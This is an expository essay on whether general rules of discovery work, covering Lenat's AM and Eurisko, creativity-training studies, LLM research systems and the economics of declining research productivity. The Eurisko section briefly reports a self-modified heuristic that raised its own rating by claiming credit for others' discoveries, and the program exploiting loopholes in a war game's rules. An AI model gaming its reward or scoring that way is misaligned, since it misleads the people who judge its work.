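AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with about 100 elementary ideas from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 243 heuristics. It kept a list of tasks, each with a rating and the reasons for doing it, and repeatedly worked on the highest-rated one. It used some heuristics to propose new definitions or experiments, and others to judge whether the results were interesting enough to pursue.

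The results startled people. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common ideas in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. AM defined the numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Twelve is one, because it has six divisors and no smaller number has more than four. AM found a pattern in their prime factors, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them before learning that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

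AM then stopped making progress. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase recalls that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

Lenat's explanation was that AM searched through short Lisp programs rather than through mathematical ideas themselves. Each program represented an idea by testing whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. To generalise the idea, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, which gave a test for lists of lists. AM then treated the new program as representing a meaningful idea, and it often did. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes this to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics, which lets short programs express common mathematical functions. A small change to one useful short program therefore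 had a good chance of producing another.

On this account AM's success "appears much more like a fluke". AM's definitions were programs, and as it built new ones out of old ones they grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Small changes to the longer programs rarely produced anything useful. Lenat had also given AM the notion of a bag, a collection in which the same item can appear more than once, and bags are a natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication. He later wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic therefore had little significance.

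Lenat and Brown add in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. It began work on number theory with rules suited to sets. They also concede that any program that generated enough short pieces of Lisp would produce some that an observer could read as sophisticated mathematics.

Other researchers doubted whether anyone could tell which parts of AM had produced its results. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat had described a very simple program in which separate heuristics did everything, but some of the published rules relied on tests he had not defined, such as whether two expressions were "structurally similar". Lenat granted much of this. He said that he had merged many of the rules when he programmed them, so AM actually had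 about 150, some very big. He maintained that the control procedure was as simple as he had said.

This matters because a big, loosely described rule can contain a lot of unstated mathematics. Lenat himself had worried that his heuristics might look general and obvious only because they encoded known mathematics. Success in one field couldn't settle that, so he tried others.

### Heuristics that rewrote heuristics

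Lenat's next program, Eurisko, explored new heuristics as well as other ideas. If a rule can change a definition in mathematics, it can also change another rule, so a program might adapt to each new field by improving its own rules.

For years, the changes that had worked on short mathematical programs almost always made a good heuristic useless, because some heuristics ran to more than a page of Lisp. Lenat fixed this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, such as one for a quick test of whether the rule might apply and another for what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to give meaningful results again.

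For example, in one run Eurisko had a heuristic that had succeeded many times, and another rule recommended generalising anything that succeeded often.

1. The successful heuristic had several conditions joined by AND. Eurisko replaced AND with OR, so that any one condition was enough.
2. The new rule claimed to be relevant much more often, but on closer testing it turned out to apply no more often than before.
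3. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
4. It gave each of these rules only some chance of being followed and recorded how they did. The one about AND and OR survived.

Letting a program change its own rules also led to odd failures. One new heuristic soon had nearly the highest possible rating, but Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. He eventually had to protect a small part of the code from changes. Another heuristic was to eliminate every heuristic that the machine had written. The first one Eurisko eliminated this way was that heuristic itself, so the others were kept.

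### The naval war game

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, which allowed about 10⁵⁰ different ships and even more possible fleets.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned those differences into rules, such as "more armour is better", and used them to choose later changes. The search took about 1,300 hours of computing.

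Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Other players' fleets had about 20 huge ships, much like Eurisko's starting design. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left to its opponent's 15 after the first exchange of fire, 70 to 11 after the second, and 46 to 1 after the fourth. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with it had ever played the game.

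Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. Every morning he read Eurisko's work from the night before, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He also said that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, not principles of naval warfare. For instance, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

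The following year, the organisers changed the rules, which made many of Eurisko's designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held, including one that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme without reaching it. Using this heuristic, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with practically no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet, and it won again. This was only a small test of transfer, because the game was the same in both years.

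### Eurisko in other fields

Lenat tried Eurisko on eight kinds of task. It did best in the war game and in the design of three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a very compact device that carried out two logical operations at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. The search produced the device only after James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, told the team that it was working at too detailed a level and they reformulated the problem.

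In mathematics, Eurisko used 50 general heuristics in place of AM's 243 and reproduced many of AM's results. Over about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. One was that if you need to reverse an operation even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to do it. But Eurisko found no powerful heuristic specific to sets or numbers. Lenat thought the subject might be too well explored, or his way of representing it too rigid.

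The closest thing to a clean test of transfer was in the board game Go. Lenat gave Eurisko general strategies, such as feints, pins and traps, taken from chess and bridge by someone who didn't know the rules of Go. The program found versions of them that applied to Go, but they were weak, and it never played very well.

Eurisko also included the most general methods, such as hill climbing and generate-and-test, as rules it could run. Lenat reports that few of them produced a useful result, and that writing a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient. This is the same trade-off between generality and strength that our baker faced, but within one program that had both kinds of rule. The comparison between general and specific rules isn't strict, because Lenat and Eurisko kept adding specific rules and never ran the general ones alone for the same number of hours.

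Lenat later listed conditions that make a field suitable. It should be little explored, a machine should be able to simulate its experiments, the space of possibilities should be too large to search by hand, and the notation should suit the objects. He admitted that the argument was circular, since he had drawn the conditions from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain. An earlier paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*, gives more basic conditions for heuristics to work in a field. People must be able to gather data, similar situations must call for similar actions, and the field must not change so fast that a rule is out of date before it becomes useful. Many sciences meet these conditions, so they do not rule out a general stock of rules, but they give little indication of how powerful those rules would be.

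### Why Lenat turned to everyday knowledge

Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, uses chemical spills to show why rules are hard to adapt. Suppose a program has separate rules for using lime on spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. The lime runs out, so someone replaces it with lye in every rule. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where lime only neutralises the acid. But with sulphuric acid, lime also forms a solid that settles out, whereas the compound lye forms stays dissolved. A program can adapt the rules safely only if it has the reason for each one.

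Lenat warned in the same paper that AM and BACON both assumed that rules for noticing patterns could be largely independent of the field. He wrote that this had worked so far but was "only an assumption".

Lenat was frustrated at having to type in concepts for every new field, and he left Eurisko for Cyc, his common-sense project. He hoped that Eurisko's methods of discovery could one day draw on Cyc's facts. His decision counts against the idea that a stock of heuristics is enough, since few people had tried harder to make one work. But it is one researcher's judgement about programs that nobody else could run. Lenat kept the source code private during his life, and it surfaced in public archives only around 2023.

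### Tests on people

Eurisko had to get its knowledge of each field from Lenat. People already have some, so the same heuristics might do more for them.

Creativity courses have the largest body of evidence. Scott, Leritz and Mumford (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training*, combined 70 studies and found an average gain of 0.68 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 75th percentile. The more effective courses taught specific thinking skills and had people practise them on realistic exercises from their own field. The advantage of field-specific exercises is some evidence that the skills are not independent of the field.

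The estimated average gain has also shrunk. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, combined 169 studies, 48 of them unpublished, with about 31,000 participants in total. The raw average gain was 0.53 standard deviations. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this in several ways lowered the average to between 0.29 and 0.32, enough to move an average student to only about the 62nd percentile. Sio and Lortie-Forgues also found weak study designs throughout the field, with little improvement over five decades, and thought these had probably inflated the average further, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.29.

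Even a solid gain of that size would be hard to interpret, because many of these studies measure creativity by asking people to list unusual uses for an ordinary object. A course that teaches people to list ideas freely will raise that score without necessarily leading them to invent more.

TRIZ, the Soviet system that matches types of engineering conflict with standard solutions, has had fewer careful trials. Birdi, Leach and Magadley (2012), in *Evaluating the Impact of TRIZ Creativity Training*, studied engineers at a large company who took a TRIZ course. They found short-term gains in problem-solving skill and in the motivation to innovate, and linked these gains to the engineers later suggesting more ideas at work. These results may not be due to Altshuller's matrix, the table TRIZ uses to match conflicts with solutions, because any well-run course shows engineers that their employer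 wants ideas, and that alone may lead them to suggest more. Testing the matrix itself would require a second group that took an equally long and enthusiastic course without it. Because the study covered only engineers working on engineering problems, it also leaves open whether TRIZ would help a biologist.

### Teaching Polya's heuristics

Mathematics teachers have tested Polya's advice more thoroughly, and for a long time the results were disappointing. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld reviewed this work in *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) and found that students could learn the heuristics, but he saw little sign that this made them better at solving new problems.

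Schoenfeld blamed the lack of detail in Polya's advice. "Try a special case" covers a family of different techniques. If a problem involves a whole number n, the student should try n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and look for a pattern. If it concerns the roots of a polynomial, the student should try a polynomial that factorises easily. In a geometry problem, the special case might be a triangle with two equal sides. A mathematician recognises these techniques in Polya's phrase because she already knows them, but a student who doesn't know them can agree with the phrase and still have no idea what to write down.

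He taught the narrower techniques explicitly, along with advice on when to use each and when to give up on an approach. In an experiment he described in *Measures of Problem-Solving Performance and of Problem-Solving Instruction* (1982), students who took such a course improved on new mathematics problems, including some unlike those they had practised. A comparison class spent the same period learning a structured way to solve problems by computer programming, and its mathematics scores hardly changed.

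The classes were small and the students had chosen their own courses, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits what Lenat saw. Rules helped once somebody had broken them down into forms that matched the subject, while a disciplined method from a neighbouring subject did little without that work. Polya's defenders could say that he never promised more, since he never expected his advice to work without practice.

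### Ten heuristics for a language model

A language model is a better candidate for Polya's advice than Eurisko or a student, because it already has some knowledge of every field. If general heuristics are weak mainly when the reader can't fill in the details, a model should be able to use them.

*Sage-Taiyi* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system built on this idea. It has ten written heuristics, such as transferring a mechanism from a similar problem, working backwards from the required outcome, and finding whatever limits a system's performance and redesigning around it. The system splits a research question into parts, generates and combines ideas for each, and records which assumptions remain untested, which helps it choose the next heuristic. For example, if several ideas depend on the same unproved premise, it looks for a prediction that would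 test the premise.

The system uses the heuristics both in their general form and in versions for particular fields, which its developers made by drawing on research papers. In chemistry, for example, the advice to choose a test that separates rival explanations becomes more specific. When two reaction mechanisms predict different sources for an atom in the product, the chemist labels one ingredient with an isotope and checks whether the label turns up in the product. Schoenfeld made the advice "try a special case" more specific in the same way.

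The laboratory tested Sage-Taiyi on 265 tasks drawn from 50 recent papers in ten disciplines, from neuroscience to economics. In each task, the system received part of the background to a study and had to propose ten research ideas. A program scored the ideas on whether they recovered what the scientists had decided and on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Sage-Taiyi scored 54.0 out of 100, against 47.9 for the best rival system, AI Scientist-v2, and 39.6 for the same language model working alone. The laboratory also compared four systems by discipline, and Sage-Taiyi came first in all ten, by 1.9 to 9.4 points.

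Sage-Taiyi's lead in ten disciplines is consistent with the idea that general rules of invention work, but nobody ran the system without its ten heuristics. The lead could come from another part of the system, such as the way it divides a question into parts or recombines ideas. In the same study, Codex and Claude Code, two general-purpose programs for running a language model, scored 39.4 and 44.1 with the same model at the same setting. Neither has a stock of scientific heuristics, yet the gap between them was nearly 5 points, compared with Sage-Taiyi's lead of about 6 over its best rival.

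Experts also used the system in five practical projects. In one, the system proposed a chemical reaction and a range of conditions to explore. A statistical optimiser then chose the conditions over 35 trials, and chemists raised the yield from a trace to 84 per cent. Each project shows that the system, experts and optimiser together can produce good work, but none had a comparison group.

The magnesium alloy project shows the risk of reading too much into such cases. The system proposed four alloys, and the experts chose the second as their starting point. After the search, the best alloy had the same composition and heat treatment as the fourth proposal, which the system had listed as the baseline with experimental support. The search may have been worth doing as confirmation, but its result was already available before it began.

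The developers leave the reuse of heuristics across fields to future work. The system can revise its general heuristics by comparing cases from different disciplines, so an experiment on this should be possible.

### Principles made afresh for each task

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *PRINCIPIA*. Their system works out its principles from the results of the task at hand and has no permanent stock of them.

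1. The system takes two similar molecules with known results, and a language model suggests why the results agree or differ. If one damages DNA and the other doesn't, the model might point to a reactive ring that only the first contains.
2. It groups similar molecules and writes a broader principle for each group, such as that molecules with this ring attached in a certain way tend to cause mutations.
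3. It uses the relevant explanations and principles to make new predictions or designs.
4. When the new results come in, it revises the explanations it used and rewrites the principles.

Kim and colleagues compared this with other kinds of help on eight yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule is toxic to the liver. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Help given to the language model | Accuracy (%) |
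|---|---|
| None | 58.3 |
| Principles from a web search | 60.2 |
| Principles the model wrote from its own knowledge | 60.7 |
| The single most similar molecule, with its answer | 61.6 |
| A running summary of the training examples | 63.3 |
| The seven most similar molecules, with their answers | 64.0 |
| Principles worked out from the training examples | 69.8 |

Principles written in advance added about 2 points, less than a single relevant example did. On two of the eight questions, the model did worse with its own principles than with no help. These principles were about the property in question, which made them more specific than anything in Polya, but they still helped very little, probably because the model already knew them. With at most 100 molecules per question, a gap of a point or two on one question means little, but the induced principles had the advantage on all eight.

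Removing the principles did lower performance. In a protein-improvement task, the basic search scored 0.245 on a measure of how good its ten best proteins were over the course of the search. Adding explanations of particular pairs raised the score to 0.337, and the full system reached 0.383. About two thirds of the gain came with the narrow explanations, and the rest with the broader principles and the other parts of the system.

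These experiments don't show any principle carrying over to a new field. In the design tasks the system starts with an empty memory, and a rule about reactive rings would not help anyone design a protein. The procedure for making principles worked for molecules, proteins and genes, though Kim and colleagues had to specify how to measure similarity in each and supply a way to score the results.

### A fair test

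The missing experiment would be easy to run on a system like Sage-Taiyi. The developers would compare the full system with a version that lacks only the ten heuristics, using the same model and the same amount of computing for both. A third version should receive scientific-sounding but useless advice of the same length in place of the heuristics, because extra text can change a model's behavior whatever its content. If the full system does no better than the third version, the content of the heuristics doesn't explain any gain over the version without them.

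Testing transfer would require writing or refining the heuristics in some disciplines and scoring them in others, for example by developing them on five of ten disciplines and holding out the other five. The field-specific versions would have to stay switched off in the held-out disciplines, or the test would again mix general advice with local knowledge. It would also help if people outside the development team chose the problems and if success meant a reaction that works or a proof that checks, because a program that grades ideas for novelty may give high scores to an unusual style.

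An equivalent test for people would randomly assign volunteers to a course in general heuristics or to an equally long and well-taught course on something else. Judges who don't know who took which course would then score the volunteers' work in a field that neither course covered. A third group could spend the same hours learning that field. This group would probably do best, and the size of its lead matters to anyone deciding how to train researchers. If heuristics gave a third of the benefit of studying the field, but did so in each of ten fields, they would be well worth learning for someone who moves between fields but not for someone who will spend a career in one.

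## Whether research is becoming less productive

If a strong general method of research were already in wide use, researchers ought to achieve more than their predecessors did. Economists have tried to measure whether they do, and the best-known study concludes that they achieve far less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation in the theory of economic growth:

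growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a crop whose yield grows by 2 per cent a year. If forty years later it takes 4,000 researchers to keep the yield growing at 2 per cent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy gives an example in a review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?* An industry's research budget grows from $20 million in 1950 to $80 million in 2000, while a scientist's salary grows from $20,000 to $80,000. By this measure, research effort is 1,000 in both years, even if half the money goes on equipment.

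Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant. If so, 1,000 researchers could keep yields growing at 2 per cent for ever, and a permanent increase in research funding would permanently raise the growth rate.

### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35 per cent a year compounded continuously, held roughly steady from 1971 until at least the mid-2010s. In the working paper that preceded the 2020 article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by skilled wages. By this measure, research effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971.

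The growth rate was the same at both dates, so research productivity fell 18-fold over the 43 years. It fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years. Each of the 21 to 22 doublings in that period took roughly 14 per cent more research effort than the one before.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which spending counts as research on chip density. The fall is 8-fold if each firm's research counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under a broader count. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's growth from a tiny firm that did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

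Chip researchers also work on things other than density. Clancy cites an objection by Kressel, who accepts that doubling the number of transistors has become harder but points to progress in other areas, such as energy efficiency. If a growing share of the industry's research went into saving energy, the 18-fold figure overstates how much harder it became to shrink transistors.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

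The table gives some of the working paper's other results. For cancer and heart disease, effort is the number of clinical trials published, and progress is the years of life saved by falling death rates.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
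| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 4-fold |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Cotton is the one exception, and only when research on pests and weeds is included. The medical figures are the least reliable. When Bloom and colleagues count all publications on cancer instead of only trials, research productivity falls by a factor of just 1.2. A count of trials also doesn't measure their size, and it would rise if the database got better at labelling trials.

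The evidence on new drugs is stronger. Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per dollar of research, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It then rose modestly, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, where each new drug has fewer patients.

Bloom and colleagues measured firms' progress by growth in sales, employment, sales per employee and stock market value. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms in their sample, by about 10 per cent a year on average. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found declines in China and Germany too. But a firm's sales may grow for reasons unrelated to its research, such as entering a larger market.

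Research could become less productive on every existing product without becoming less productive overall, if the greatest progress comes from inventing new kinds of product, as when cars replaced horses. To check this, Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across the whole economy using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Research productivity fell here too, by a factor of 41. The rise in research effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth in total factor productivity for a factor of less than 2. Economists have blamed part of the slowdown on the shift towards services and on workers moving less often, but most of the fall in research productivity would remain even if none of the slowdown were due to technology.

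### Why it might be happening

Research may become less productive because people find the easy ideas first. In the usual formula, research productivity is proportional to 1/A^β, where A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For chips, β is about 0.19, so research productivity falls by about an eighth each time density doubles. It fell much more per doubling for crops. Yields of the four main crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, and in that single doubling corn research lost most of its productivity, a loss that took chip research more than twenty doublings.

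The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another cause in 2009, the "burden of knowledge". As discoveries accumulate, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to them. They can study for longer, which shortens their careers, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams had grown.

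By a rough calculation, this could explain only part of the decline. Suppose inventors still retire at 65 but start at 31 instead of 25, so that they work for 34 years instead of 40, and that a project which once needed one person now needs three. Each researcher would then produce about 28 per cent as much over a career. That is a fall of between three- and fourfold, far smaller than an 18-fold or 41-fold one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that specialists also become worse at spotting connections between fields.

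Other possible causes lie in how societies organise research. Clancy lists companies' retreat from basic science, the ageing of the scientific workforce, and the growing use of citations to judge scientists. Which explanation is right matters because a government can change how it funds scientists but can't replenish easy discoveries once they have been made. Research productivity figures don't distinguish between the explanations, since each would make the figures fall.

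The average researcher might also have become less talented as research expanded. Bloom and colleagues partly account for this, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort.

### Percentages or bushels

All these results except the medical ones count research productivity as constant only if constant effort produces constant percentage growth. Critics think constant absolute growth is an equally good standard. If the same researchers add two bushels an acre every year, it seems odd to say that they are becoming less productive.

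The table shows how three hypothetical crops change over 50 years, to illustrate how much depends on this choice. Each starts with 1,000 researchers, a yield of 100 bushels an acre and an annual gain of 2 bushels an acre.

| Crop | Researchers | Yield | Yearly gain | Percentage growth per researcher | Bushels gained per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 1,000 | 200 | 2 bushels (1%) | halves | stays the same |
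| Rye | 2,000 | 269 | 5.4 bushels (2%) | halves | rises by a third |
| Oats | 2,000 | 200 | 2 bushels (1%) | falls to a quarter | halves |

The two measures lead to different conclusions about whether research on barley and rye has become less productive. Both show a decline for oats, but by different amounts.

Real corn could be like either barley or oats, depending on which research is counted. According to Clancy, yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, which makes corn look like barley. But Bloom and colleagues count only research on corn, and find that it grew at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. On that count corn is like oats, and its research productivity fell on either measure.

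Chips are a more extreme case than rye. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density rose about three-million-fold and research effort rose 18-fold, so by 2014 each researcher was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip every year as in 1971. Few people would say that chip researchers had become 160,000 times better at their jobs, so percentages seem the more sensible measure when a technology changes this much.

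Measuring progress in absolute rather than percentage terms doesn't eliminate the decline in research productivity in medicine or the economy as a whole. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues already used an absolute measure, years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade. For the whole economy, suppose total factor productivity had risen fivefold since the 1930s, which is generous. Each percentage point of growth would then represent five times as large an absolute gain, and the 41-fold fall in research productivity would shrink to about 8-fold.

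Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, replied that they would have objected much less to a paper with that title whose claims went no further.

### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth appears in their results as a shortage of ideas. For example, if farmers were reluctant to buy better seeds, yields would stagnate however good the plant breeders were.

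Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore asked separately whether research still produces as many patents as it used to and whether patents are still associated with growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records on nearly every private US firm with employees, from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Patents can become more trivial, but citations by other firms per dollar also rose overall, as did the number per dollar of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per dollar fell, which may be why earlier studies of listed companies found a decline. Patenting has also shifted away from manufacturers, whose share of patents dropped from over 70 per cent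 in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s.

Firms' patenting also became more responsive to research. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research obtained about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained about 4.6 per cent more. Fort and colleagues used 18 combinations of measures to check whether the average firm's patenting declined after allowing for its research. It declined steadily in only two, but one of those was the most obvious comparison, between patents granted and research spending.

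Patents also remained linked to growth. At the start of the period, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster over five years. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. These are correlations, and thriving firms may simply patent more.

Growth that patents don't account for, however, rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily to about its level in the late 1970s. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. They also note that many US firms have moved production abroad, where their sales don't appear in the data. An essay in Asterisk attributes the decline to markets instead, citing research showing that the average firm's productivity has kept growing as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

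This is good evidence against the claim that firms get fewer patents for their money. It is weaker evidence against Bloom and colleagues, because they measure productivity by growth rates and patents per dollar measures absolute output. Suppose a firm with 100 patents adds 10 a year with the same research budget. After ten years it has 200 patents and still adds 10 a year. Its patents per dollar haven't changed, but the growth rate of its stock has halved, from 10 per cent to 5. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They report that the total US stock of patents has been growing faster, but research spending has roughly tripled since 1977, and productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it would be constant only if the growth rate had tripled too.

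### Higher returns that don't last

In a US Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They used about 670,000 yearly observations of individual factories to compare each factory's output, given its labour, machines and materials, with the research its owner had done the year before.

In 1977–1991, a firm that did twice as much research as a similar firm had factories that were about 0.7 per cent more productive. In 2008–2018 the difference was about 1.3 per cent. These differences might arise because successful firms spend more on research, but a test that used only the differences in spending that tax credits would predict gave nearly the same result. If research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, a firm's estimated return on an extra dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 per cent to 23.5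 per cent.

Ando and colleagues ask why managers kept increasing their research budgets if research was becoming 8 to 10 per cent less productive every year. Market growth can explain this. A 1 per cent better chip is worth far more when a billion people buy chips than when a few thousand laboratories do, so a firm may willingly pay more for the same percentage improvement.

Ando and colleagues ask why firms did not spend even more on research, since returns had more than doubled. They answer that new products become obsolete faster. For example, VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals, and lost its market to Lotus in 1983. Ando and colleagues estimate how fast research loses value from how strongly firms cut research when their rivals do more. By this estimate, research lost about 12 per cent of its value a year in the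 early period, or half in about five years. In the latest period it lost 32 per cent a year, or half in about two years.

They conclude that the net return, after obsolescence, may not have risen at all. But they compare obsolescence with gross returns calculated at one fixed rate of obsolescence. If research lost 10 per cent of its value a year in the early period and 30 per cent in the latest one, which is closer to their own estimates, their figures imply that the gross return rose from about 6 to 48 per cent, much more than obsolescence did. The margins of error are wide, so the net return could have risen or fallen.

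The more important limit is that these are returns to the firm. When Lotus took VisiCalc's customers, it gained all of their spending, but the public gained only the improvement over VisiCalc. If more research goes into replacing rivals' products, each firm can earn more from research while the economy gains little. This would fit both the rising returns in manufacturing and the falling research productivity of the economy as a whole.

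### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Another way to look for a decline is to ask whether new work still changes the direction of its field. Clancy reports a study by Park and colleagues, who found that the typical paper has become steadily less disruptive. The measure compares later papers that cite a work with later papers that cite the sources it built on:

disruption = (papers citing only the work − papers citing both) ÷ (all papers citing the work, its sources or both)

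If six later papers cite only the work, two cite both the work and its sources, and two cite only its sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A work scores 1 if all the later papers cite only the work, and −1 if they all cite both.

The score depends on how people write reference lists as well as on the science. If lists grow longer, a later paper is more likely to cite a work's sources along with the work, and the score falls. Missing records also affect the score. If the database is missing the reference list of the work above, all eight papers that cite it count as citing only the work, and its score rises from 0.4 to 1. A database with more such gaps for older papers would show a decline even if nothing else had changed. The central dispute is over how much of the measured decline comes from these effects, so the trend is a poor basis for any firm conclusion.

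Fort and colleagues count breakthrough patents without using citations, and they find no steady decline. Breakthroughs surged during the boom in personal computers and the internet, collapsed, and had begun to recover by the end of the data. This looks more like bursts following new technologies than a gradual exhaustion of ideas.

Clancy's other measures of science give mixed results. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 per cent of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50 per cent. But scientists asked to choose the more important of two prize-winning discoveries showed no clear preference for those of recent decades. The number of different phrases in equal samples of paper titles, a rough measure of how many topics scientists are working on, grew from 1900 until about 2005 and has since fallen.

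Economics is a small test case of whether new topics make up for exhausted ones. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 300,000 economics papers published between 1950 and 2020 into 90 topics. Topics typically grew, peaked and then declined as a share of the field, while new ones replaced them and the total number of papers grew by 3.2 per cent a year. But the number of authors grew by 4.7 per cent a year, so papers per author fell to little more than a third of their initial level over the 70 years. The number of papers is a weak measure of ideas, and Aghion and colleagues attribute the gap to authors increasingly publishing in other journals as well.

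### If research effort stopped growing

Steady percentage progress has needed more and more research in nearly every field measured. The critics mostly accept this. Fort and colleagues find the same pattern in their own data, where research spending has roughly tripled since 1977 while the growth rate of sales per worker has stayed fairly steady. They disagree with Bloom and colleagues about where productivity is lost, and their evidence makes it likely that some of the loss occurs after an idea is found, when firms try to use, sell or copy it.

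Where the loss occurs may not matter much for the pace of progress. If the formula for chips is right and research effort had stopped growing in 2014, the growth rate of chip density would have halved after about 15 years. By then density would have risen about 36-fold, compared with roughly 170-fold under Moore's law. Density would keep rising, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

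By these same figures, the productivity of chip research has been halving every ten years, so a tool that doubled what every chip researcher could do would make up for about a decade of decline.

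## What earlier general research tools did to the pace of discovery

Few tools have doubled what every researcher could do, but writing, statistics and the computer all helped in many fields at once, so they are a partial test of what a general method might achieve. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Robin Hanson looks for times when innovation itself became faster, and finds only four since life began. The table gives his estimates of how fast growth was after each one, measured by the size of the largest animal brains for the first, human population for the next two, and economic output for the last.

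| What arrived | Doubling time afterwards | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 30 million years | from nothing |
| Human culture | 250,000 years | about 120-fold |
| Farming | 1,000 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | about 67-fold |

Hanson thinks all four raised the growth rate by making innovations spread faster, not by providing better ways to create them. Reproduction spreads useful genes, and culture let people copy one another's behaviour. Farming probably joined scattered groups into one network of travel, trade and conquest. He is least sure about industry, but guesses that the cause was European science, in which distant experts shared techniques in Latin and mathematics. Language, writing and computing did not change the growth rate when they appeared, though he thinks they may have been necessary preparation.

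If he is right, the improvements that mattered most were not methods of discovery. But a reader of the post pointed out that creating and spreading are hard to separate. Copying introduces small variations, and natural selection depends on both the variations and the copies.

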